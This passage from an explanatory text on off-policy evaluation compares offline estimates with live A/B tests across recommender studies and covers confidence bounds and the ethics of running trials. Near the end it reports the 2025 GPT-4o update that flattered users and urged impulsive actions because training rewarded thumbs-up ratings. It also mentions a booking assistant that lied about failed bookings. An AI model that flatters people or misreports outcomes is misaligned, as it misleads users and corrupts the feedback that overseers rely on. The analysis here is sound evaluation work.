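A longer test that randomizes individuals is still biased by competition, and a two-week cluster-randomized test misses most user learning. Neither captures adaptation that spreads through a whole population, such as when customers share a trick online for reaching staff.

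Teams often keep improving the new version during a long test, so the result describes a series of policies instead of the final one. Clustered tests also need many clusters to detect small effects. Suppose the help assistant serves 40 companies and assigns 20 of them to each policy for six months, so that colleagues who share advice all get the same one. If average satisfaction varies between companies with a standard deviation of 8 points, the estimated difference between the policies has a standard error of 2.5 points. The test would reliably detect a difference of about 7 points, but would usually miss the 2.4-point gain that remains after customers tire of long replies.

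## How well offline estimates have predicted live tests

A short A/B test can show whether an offline estimate of a new policy's immediate effect is right, but not how people will adapt to the policy. The click rates Yahoo estimated by replaying its log came very close to the live ones, but the log was uniformly random, which is unusually favourable for offline estimation.

Teams often need the order of the candidate policies more than their exact values, because they can test only a few live. A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's rank correlation. If $C$ pairs of policies are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, it is

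$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random ones average 0.

### Twelve playlist recommenders at Spotify

*Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) compared offline estimates with live results for 12 recommenders that Spotify tested in summer 2018. The recommenders chose mainly from about 200 playlists. The reward was 1 if a user who saw a playlist streamed a track from it for at least 30 seconds. Most of the estimates used 1.34 million records from other production systems, but one used only 6,285 sessions in which Spotify had shuffled the playlists completely at random.

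| Offline estimate | Pairs in the live order, of 66 | $\tau$ | $\tau$ without the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights capped at 1,000,000 | 47 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Weights capped at 100 | 44 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Weights capped at 100,000, self-normalised | 54 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Uncapped weights, shuffled sessions only | 46 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Only the 0.64 is significantly better than a random order. The last column leaves out the baseline system, which came last in the live test and in every offline ranking and so made the agreement look better.

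The self-normalised estimate ranked the two best systems above the rest, but in the wrong order. It was much less accurate about the size of the improvement, putting the live winner's streaming rate at 2.6 times the baseline's when the true ratio was 1.56.

The cap of 100 gave the worst ranking. It also found the largest number of significant differences, in 57 of the 66 pairs, but 19 of those were in the opposite order to the live results. The self-normalised estimate found only 28 significant differences, two of which were in the wrong order.

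As in the help assistant's log, a low cap shrinks the standard errors but biases the estimates downward. The bias tends to be larger for systems that differ more from the logging policy. Suppose two systems both have a true value of 0.60, and the cap removes 10% of the reward from one and 40% from the other, giving estimates of 0.54 and 0.36. A longer log would make this false difference more statistically significant rather than correct it.

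### Modelling what the cap removes

Capping caused even more trouble at the advertising company Criteo, where an action is a whole ordered list of products. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, wanted to detect a 1% change in performance. In the A/B test they examined, they needed a cap below about 100 to keep the variance small enough. But without assumptions about the rewards the cap removes, they could guarantee a small enough bias only with a cap above $10^{23}$.

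They therefore tried to estimate the missing rewards. Self-normalisation does this crudely, by assuming that the average reward is the same in the part that the cap removes as in the rest. Gilotte and colleagues give an example where this fails. Registered customers make up 10% of the total and earn the company 10 each under the old policy and 12 under the new one. Other customers earn it 1 each under either policy. The new policy is therefore worth 2.1 and the old one 1.9. If the cap removes 30% of the new policy's probability for registered customers and none for the others, the self-normalised estimate is

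$$\frac{0.1\times0.7\times12+0.9\times1}{0.1\times0.7+0.9}=1.8,$$

and the company would reject an improvement.

One solution is to group contexts by their predicted reward and normalise within each group. Another is to correct every record separately:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\min(w_i,M)\,r_i}{s(x_i)},\qquad s(x)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\min(w,M)}{w}\;\Big|\;x\right].$$

Here $s(x)$ is the share of the new policy's probability that remains after capping in context $x$. The software can estimate it by drawing lists from the new policy, without showing them to anyone. In the example, $s$ is 0.7 for registered customers and 1 for the others, which gives the correct 2.1. The method still assumes that the lists affected by the cap are about as good as the other lists in the same context.

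Gilotte and colleagues compared the estimators with 39 live A/B tests, all using a cap of 100 and a measure based on clicks:

| Estimator | Correlation with the live change | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Capped and self-normalised | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Normalised within groups | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Corrected for each record | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

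The researchers consider missed improvements more serious than false alarms, because the company never tests a missed improvement, while a false alarm leads to only one extra A/B test. The last method is useful by that standard, although its correlation of 0.49 means that it explained only about a quarter of the variation in live results. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the live tests.

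### The Open Bandit Dataset

Outside researchers could not repeat these comparisons because the data were private. Criteo published a log of 103 million banner ads, described in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016), but it came from a single policy, so there was no live result from a second policy to compare with an estimate. The log did show how quickly weighting becomes unreliable as banners hold more products. The average inverse propensity was 12 for banners with one product and 3.5 billion for banners with six.

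The Open Bandit Dataset, a public log from the online store ZOZOTOWN, lets researchers check offline estimates against live results. For seven days in November 2019, the store randomly assigned each page view to one of two policies. One chose items uniformly at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, which favours items that have earned more clicks but still tries uncertain ones. A researcher can estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log and compare the estimate with the rate that policy actually achieved.

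These are typical errors, in percentage points, when Saito and colleagues used 300,000 records from the random policy to estimate the click rate of Thompson sampling:

| Campaign | Actual click rate | Lead over the random policy | Inverse propensity | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.50% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Men's | 0.67% | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
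| Women's | 0.64% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

A live test with as many records would have a standard error of about 0.01 points. On the full catalogue, weighting was accurate enough to identify the better policy, but the direct method's error was as large as the difference between the policies. On women's items, the direct method was accurate enough and weighting was not. The researchers could not tell from the log which estimator to trust.

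In the reverse test, which estimated the random policy's click rate from the Thompson sampling log, a doubly robust estimator that smoothly shrinks large weights was the most accurate method in every campaign. With only 10,000 records, the direct method was the most accurate on men's and women's items, but its typical error was more than half the click rate it was estimating. The data set has only two policies, so it can't show how well an estimator would rank a dozen policies.

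### Held-out accuracy at OTTO and TV 2

Many teams hide the last item that each person chose and check whether the recommender ranks it highly, instead of using an off-policy estimator. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested this approach at the German online shop OTTO. They trained one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders, and gave each of five user groups a different setting. The experiment covered 26.5 million impressions over two weeks.

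A 1% increase in the share of clicked items that the model ranked in its top 20 went with a 0.9% increase in the live click rate and a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order. To predict units sold, Wilm and Normann had to multiply the share of clicked items in the top 20 by the share of those items that people went on to order. The results are encouraging for adjustments to one model, but they cover only five settings, so they give little evidence about comparisons between different kinds of model.

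In 2024, the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 compared offline and live results for the recommendations it shows when a film or series ends. *Evaluating Sequential Recommendations in the Wild*, by Klimashevskaia, Alvsvåg and colleagues, compared an older model based on people's long-term tastes with a hybrid that gave most weight to what they had just watched. The offline score is higher when a model ranks the title the person watched next closer to the top of its list. The hybrid scored 0.202 and the older model 0.005. In the live test, people clicked on 1.65% of the hybrid's recommendations and 1.73% of the older model's.

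People who clicked on the hybrid's recommendations were more likely to watch at least half of the video (26.7%, against 24.2%), and TV 2 cares more about viewing than clicks. Combining these rates with the click rates gives the hybrid about 5% more half-watched videos per recommendation shown. Chance could explain a difference of that size in a test of roughly a million recommendations, so the hybrid's lead, which was fortyfold offline, was at best small in the live test.

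A model scored well offline if it predicted what people watched under the old system, where 25 titles accounted for more than half of all viewing time. The result is therefore evidence against using held-out accuracy to estimate a policy's value. It is not evidence against importance weighting, which the researchers did not try.

### Ads without recorded propensities

In advertising, auctions and business rules often change what the ranking model chose, and the log contains no usable propensities. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) estimated importance weights by training a classifier to tell which policy an ad display came from. If the classifier estimates that a display is three times as likely to have come from the new policy as from the old one, the display's weight is 3. They also used these weights to train a reward model that is most accurate on the displays the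 new policy would produce.

Meta ran the existing policy and five candidates live, so the researchers knew which candidate had the highest click rate. They repeated the offline comparison on 50 random subsamples of the data. Random guessing would pick the best candidate 20% of the time.

| Estimator | Average error in value | Picked the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity, estimated weights | 4.1% | 24% |
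| Direct method, ordinary reward model | 14.1% | 36% |
| Direct method, weighted reward model | 11.6% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weighted reward model | 2.0% | 44% |

The direct method had larger errors than inverse propensity scoring but was better for choosing among candidates. An error that raises every candidate's estimate equally doesn't change their ranking, while small errors in different directions can change it.

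In Malmir and colleagues' simulator, the last estimator picked the best candidate 90% of the time even when coverage was poor. The simulated candidates' values were about 5% apart, though. In the real data, the weighted direct method put its top candidate only 0.15% ahead of the next on average, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. The researchers concluded that the real candidates needed an A/B test.

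### Predictions made before the test

Meta's reward model for hearts predicted live changes in hearts well. In a later study of a Meta assistant, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) made their predictions before each experiment began. They ran each new version of the assistant on 4,832 logged conversations and used a classifier to score how likely users were to return within six hours. A formula fitted to earlier A/B tests combined this score with three other facts known before launch, including whether the new version belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the existing one. They then applied the formula unchanged to later experiments.

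Across 113 comparisons in eight of these experiments, the formula predicted a significant change in engagement 75 times. It was right 58 times, and the other 17 comparisons showed no significant change. The classifier's score alone predicted a significant change 72 times. It was right 24 times and got the direction wrong 31 times.

Most of this improvement came from the capability tiers. When the two versions were in different tiers, all 33 of the formula's predictions were right, compared with 1 of the classifier's 32. In an earlier batch, the tier alone correctly predicted all 22 such comparisons. When both versions were in the same tier, the formula was right in 25 of 42 predictions and the classifier in 23 of 40. A developer choosing between two similar models can therefore expect the formula's accuracy to be closer to 60% than to 100%.

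### Conditions for close agreement

Offline estimates have been most accurate when the log contained recorded random choices and the new policy changed little. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used logged selection probabilities to estimate how much engagement would fall if Netflix removed particular rows of titles from its home page. Compared with 11 A/B tests that had removed rows, the estimates explained 82% of the variation in the live effects. Removing a row leaves most of the page as it was, whereas a new policy at Criteo could replace the entire list. Accurate estimates also require enough random data. Spotify's shuffled sessions were completely random, but there were too few of them.

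Offline estimates also match live tests less closely when the outcome depends on more steps after the policy's decision. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) evaluated a rule for when to fetch shopping recommendations. Offline replay predicted almost exactly how often the rule would fetch them and how many people would see, because the rule controls both directly. It reliably predicted the direction of the change in clicks, but indicated only a trend for measures of whole sessions.

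Comparing policies on the same log, unlike comparing them live, cancels some of the error in their estimates. If the log happens to contain unusually satisfied users, every estimate rises together. When two estimates each have a standard error of 2 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 points, compared with 2.8 for independent estimates. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, 2026) shows that offline evaluation can therefore choose the wrong algorithm less often than an A/B test. Only shared errors cancel, so a cap that removes more reward from one policy than another still distorts the ranking.

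### Why published comparisons may flatter the methods

In several of these studies, the researchers could compare estimators with live results they already had. Gruson and colleagues tried many caps, with and without normalisation, and Guo and colleagues chose their estimator after trying several. A team evaluating a new policy has to choose an estimator before it has live results. If ten unrelated methods each ranked the 12 Spotify systems at random, the best would reach a $\tau$ of about 0.34 on average. Picking the best of many methods is unlikely to explain all of the $\tau$ of 0.64, but the same settings would probably do worse on the next 12 systems.

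Companies also decide which comparisons to publish, and they have little reason to describe an evaluation method that failed. Some failures are published anyway. Klimashevskaia and colleagues cite three studies in which offline results agreed with tests on users and seven in which they did not. This is not a systematic count, and much of this literature concerns held-out accuracy rather than off-policy estimators.

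Live results also exist only for policies that somebody chose to test. If a company drops every policy with a poor offline estimate, nobody learns which of them would have succeeded, so the published record understates how many improvements were missed. This selection can also make a method look worse than it is, because the remaining policies are similar in quality and harder to rank. Meta fixed the formula and the predictions in advance, which removes the advantage of hindsight, but its 113 comparisons still include only versions that reached a live test.

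## When a policy must still be tested on people

The help assistant's log puts the value of sending 80% long replies at 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the present policy. The company could respond in several ways, from dropping the idea to giving every customer the new policy. Before it considers the size of the gain, it should look for problems that more data of the same kind would not fix:

1. Check coverage. If the average importance weight is well below 1 or the effective sample size is small, the log contains too little evidence about the actions the new policy would take.
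2. Ask what could confound the log. Random draws with recorded probabilities rule this out. If people made the choices, calculate how strongly an unrecorded fact would have to influence them to explain the new policy's lead.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value.
4. Compare the bound with the present policy's value, plus whatever gain would make the change worthwhile.
5. Choose the next step:

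| Evidence from the log | Next step |
|---|---|
| Even an optimistic estimate is below the present policy's value | Reject the policy |
| Coverage is adequate, but the lower bound is too low | Collect more data, with more randomisation among actions that seem safe |
| Important actions are missing, or confounding could explain the lead | Run a small trial if the worst plausible harm is mild and reversible, and otherwise reject or redesign the policy |
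| The lower bound is high enough | Run a small trial, then release the policy in stages |

The last row still includes a trial because the bound accounts only for sampling error. Customers may adapt to the new policy, and the logged reward may not measure what is good for them.

### A lower bound with few assumptions

A quick 95% lower limit is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, or 0.59 for the new policy. This assumes that the estimate's errors are roughly normal, which can be badly wrong when a few heavily weighted records dominate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived a bound that does not need this assumption. Let $X_i$ be a record's reward times its weight, or a whole trajectory's total reward (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) times the trajectory's weight. Cap each one at $c$, so that $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$. Then, with probability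 at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2\,s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7\,c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar Y$ and $s_Y^2$ are the average and variance of the capped values. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. Missing actions do not invalidate it either, because they count as earning zero, the lowest possible reward. Confounding does.

A low cap discards too much reward, and a high one makes the last term large. Thomas and colleagues choose the cap using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest, because the guarantee requires a cap that does not depend on the records being averaged.

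No weight in the help assistant's log exceeds 4, so the company can set $c=4$ in advance. The 95% lower confidence bound is 0.66 − 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.51, just below the present policy's 0.54. With about 1,500 records in the same proportions, the bound would exceed 0.54.

Capping large weighted returns helps more when interactions are long. Thomas and colleagues tested this on 100,000 simulated runs of Mountain Car, each with up to 20 steps. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but a single one could have exceeded a billion. A standard inequality that depends on the largest possible value gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million on the expected return, which cannot be negative. Their new bound, which capped weighted returns near 100, was 0.154.

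They also worked through a decision made in stages, using a simulator built from a large company's website data. The existing ad policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 steps. After 2 million logged trajectories, the lower bound for a new policy was 0.077, a guaranteed gain that might be too small to justify the cost of switching. Another 3 million trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803. Deploying the new policy in the simulator and adding a million of its trajectories raised the bound to 0.081 (the paper prints 0.81, evidently a misprint). The policy's true value was about 0.086.

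Repeated checks weaken the guarantee. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presents an algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum value and an error rate $\delta$. The chance that it returns a policy below that minimum is at most $\delta$. The original paper limited the chance of any such error over $k$ rounds of improvement to $2\delta$, but Thomas (2017) corrected the limit to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. By the same reasoning, three 95% bounds in the marketing example could have up to a 15% chance of at least one error. Allowing a 1.67% chance of error for each check would limit the overall chance to about 5%.

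### Choosing which candidates to try

A team often has dozens of candidates whose estimates are too close to separate. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, use the log for a first estimate of every candidate and then choose live trials one at a time. If policy $k$ has an offline estimate $\rho_k$ and $N_k$ live results $r_{k,i}$, the two kinds of evidence combine as

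$$y_k=\frac{\rho_k/\sigma_\rho^2+\sum_i r_{k,i}/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_\rho^2+N_k/\sigma_r^2},$$

where $\sigma_\rho^2$ is the variance of the offline error and $\sigma_r^2$ that of a single live result. The help assistant's offline estimate of 0.66 is worth about 120 live customers. If the company tried the policy on 100 customers and satisfied 58, the combined estimate would be 0.62, with a standard error of 0.032. Neither source alone is that precise.

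This calculation assumes that the error in the offline estimate averages to zero. If the log is confounded, the estimate's standard error is too small to use as $\sigma_\rho$, and the log gets too much weight. Konyushkova and colleagues instead estimate $\sigma_\rho$ while fitting their model. This can allow for larger errors, but it does not correct a bias that favours one kind of policy.

The method also shares evidence between candidate policies. It measures how differently two policies act in a sample of logged situations, and assumes that policies that act similarly have similar values. A trial of one policy therefore updates the estimates for similar ones. The next policy tested is the one whose estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty is highest. This rule can be optimistic rather than pessimistic because the trial will correct an estimate that is too high.

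In simulated robot-arm tasks with 200 candidate policies, adding fewer than 100 trials to fitted Q evaluation more than halved the gap between the chosen policy and the best one. Testing the candidates equally often without using the log did worse than using only the log. On a real robot, where the offline ranking was already very good, combining the log with trials took up to 200 trials to improve on it. Some offline estimators ranked policies so badly that ignoring them might have been better.

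None of these trials involved people. The researchers assume that a robot's hardware will stop an unsafe policy, but a harmful conversation has no such physical limit. Human responses also vary a lot compared with the differences a test needs to detect. To distinguish satisfaction rates of 64% and 66% reliably, the company would need about 9,000 customers on each policy.

### Getting more information from an A/B test

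Suppose two policies choose reply lengths by fixed rules and agree on 90% of questions. On those questions, customers in both groups get the same reply, so any difference in satisfaction is due to chance. An ordinary A/B test still includes these outcomes in its averages. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, removes this noise by treating the whole test as a log from a mixture of the two policies. If a share $p$ of people get the new policy $\pi$ and the rest get the present policy $\pi_0$, the estimated gain is

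$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{g_i-h_i}{p\,g_i+(1-p)\,h_i}\,(r_i-\beta),$$

where $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the probabilities that the new and present policies, respectively, would take the logged action, and $\beta$ is a constant baseline. The fraction is the record's weight, which is zero wherever the policies are equally likely to take the logged action. In the example, this cuts the variance by about 90%.

The method also helps when policies overlap only partly. In a test that splits 2,000 customers evenly between 20% and 80% long replies, each long reply gets a weight of 1.2 and each short one −1.2. The standard error falls from 2.2 percentage points to 1.3, which an ordinary test would need almost three times as many customers to match. Jeunen proves that, with the best baseline, the variance is never higher than in the ordinary comparison. For each action, the average squared weight falls by

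$$\frac{\pi\,\pi_0}{p(1-p)\,\big(p\pi+(1-p)\pi_0\big)^2},$$

which is positive whenever both policies could take the action.

Splitting traffic unevenly between two policies can give a more precise test than splitting it evenly. In one simulation, the current policy took a single safe action 95% of the time and the new one explored 100 actions. Giving 81% of traffic to the new policy reduced the variance by 18% compared with an even split. But it would also expose many more people to an untested policy, so a company might reasonably choose the less precise even split.

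*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2026) extends the idea to sequences of actions. In simulations of single decisions with equal groups, the method reduced variance 19-fold for very similar policies, 2.8-fold for less similar ones and 1.1-fold for very different ones. The gain disappears when the reward comes only after many steps. If one policy always sends short replies and the other sends a long one 5% of the time, only 8% of the second policy's 50-reply conversations could have come from the first. The same problem arises within a single reply from a language model.

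User adaptation can also bias the single-decision version, because cases where both groups get the same action are uninformative only if both groups respond to it in the same way. In the earlier example of customers who tire of long replies, the true long-run gain from 80% long replies is 2.4 points, which an ordinary test would find if it ran long enough. The reweighted estimate would be 6.2 points, because it pools long replies to tired customers with long replies to customers who rarely get them.

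### When an A/B test picks the wrong policy more often

An A/B test usually measures each policy more precisely than a log does, but it can still be worse at showing which of two policies is better. Two estimates from the same log share errors that cancel when the policies are compared. The two groups in an A/B test contain different people, so their errors do not cancel.

Konishi measured the effect with KuaiRec's nearly complete record of viewers' responses, from which Konishi could calculate the true values. When two recommenders were fairly similar, an ordinary A/B test picked the worse one in 27% of 10,000 simulated trials, compared with 9% for inverse propensity scoring on one recommender's log. The A/B test both overestimated the worse recommender and underestimated the better one in 20% of trials, compared with 3% for the offline method. When the recommenders differed a lot, large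 weights made the offline comparison unreliable.

Off-policy estimators can improve the analysis of A/B tests, but they don't replace the tests. Konishi's estimator reached a 5% error rate with 100 to 200 records, while ordinary averages needed 350 to 400. For single decisions and an even split, it equals Jeunen's formula with $\beta=0$, though it is derived differently. Both results come from simulations with known propensities and people who did not adapt, so they address random error but not the biases that make a live test necessary.

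### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A live test can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

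OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. The A/B tests tracked ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Within two days of the full release, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

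The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation. According to that summary, the version won its A/B test because users returned more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone had specifically warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI, however, says that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

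On either account, a larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have produced the same result with more confidence. The training and the test also both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if people reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then registers as an improvement in the test.

OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good, to give more weight to expert testing and to add a sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on fixed prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The offline and live results agree well, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training,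 so a measure separate from that reward would be stronger evidence.

### What to measure, for how long and on whom

A trial needs at least one measure that training did not reward and that shows whether people were better off. For the booking assistant that lied about failed bookings, this could be the share of customers who actually had a ticket. For personal advice, the company could ask users a follow-up question weeks later and have experts judge a random sample of conversations. It should decide in advance which results would stop the trial, because otherwise it may overlook them if approval rises.

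The trial should last until people's responses settle and the outcome of interest has had time to appear. A few days may be enough to find a broken feature, but fatigue, dependence and changes in trust take longer to show. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If effects spread between users, the trial must also assign whole groups of users to each policy.

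The participants should be a random sample of the people who will get the policy. OpenAI's planned "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model before release, can reveal faults early, but volunteers may respond differently from everyone else. The test also needs enough people from small groups to analyze each group separately. If 2% of users are vulnerable, detecting a ten-point fall in how well they do takes about 400 vulnerable users on each policy, which requires a random sample of about 20,000 users per policy.

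Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a trial gives the new policy to 10,000 people and none of them suffers a particular serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so that rate would mean harm to 150,000 people. Targeted tests can help before anyone is exposed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new evaluations, including one for emotional reliance, that accompanied work with more than 170 mental health experts. Such tests cover only the harms someone thought to look for, so monitoring has to continue after release.

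### The ethics of running a trial or not running one

A trial exposes people to a policy that may be worse than the current one, often without their knowledge. The people harmed may not be the ones who benefit from what the company learns. Consent matters more as the possible harm grows, so it is more important when a patient might get the wrong dose than when a customer might get an overlong reply.

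Not running a trial can also harm people, though they are harder to identify. If the help assistant serves 100,000 customers a year and the new policy would raise the share who are satisfied by 2.4 percentage points in the long run, keeping the old policy leaves 2,400 more people dissatisfied every year. If a trial gave 1,000 customers a policy that turned out to be ten percentage points worse, it would leave 100 more people dissatisfied, but only once. This comparison favours a trial when the harm is mild, but a higher total of satisfied customers cannot justify a serious risk to one person.

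The hormone therapy trial described earlier harmed some of its participants, but without it many more women might have taken the therapy to protect their hearts. The AI Clinician presents the same dilemma. If its doses are better than doctors' own, patients are dying because no trial has shown this. But if its apparent advantage is due to confounding, following its advice could kill patients. A cautious trial would let doctors overrule the system and would stop as soon as patients did clearly worse.

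Releasing a policy to everyone without a trial is still an experiment on people. It exposes all of them at once, with no comparison group to reveal any harm. Better statistics reduce the harm a trial can do, because a test that needs a third as many customers exposes a third as many to a bad policy.

The hardest choice is whether to include vulnerable people. Leaving them out protects them during the trial, but the company then gets its first evidence of how the policy affects them only after full release. It could instead include them once the policy has done well with others, starting with a small group who have agreed to take part, and have trained staff review their conversations each day.
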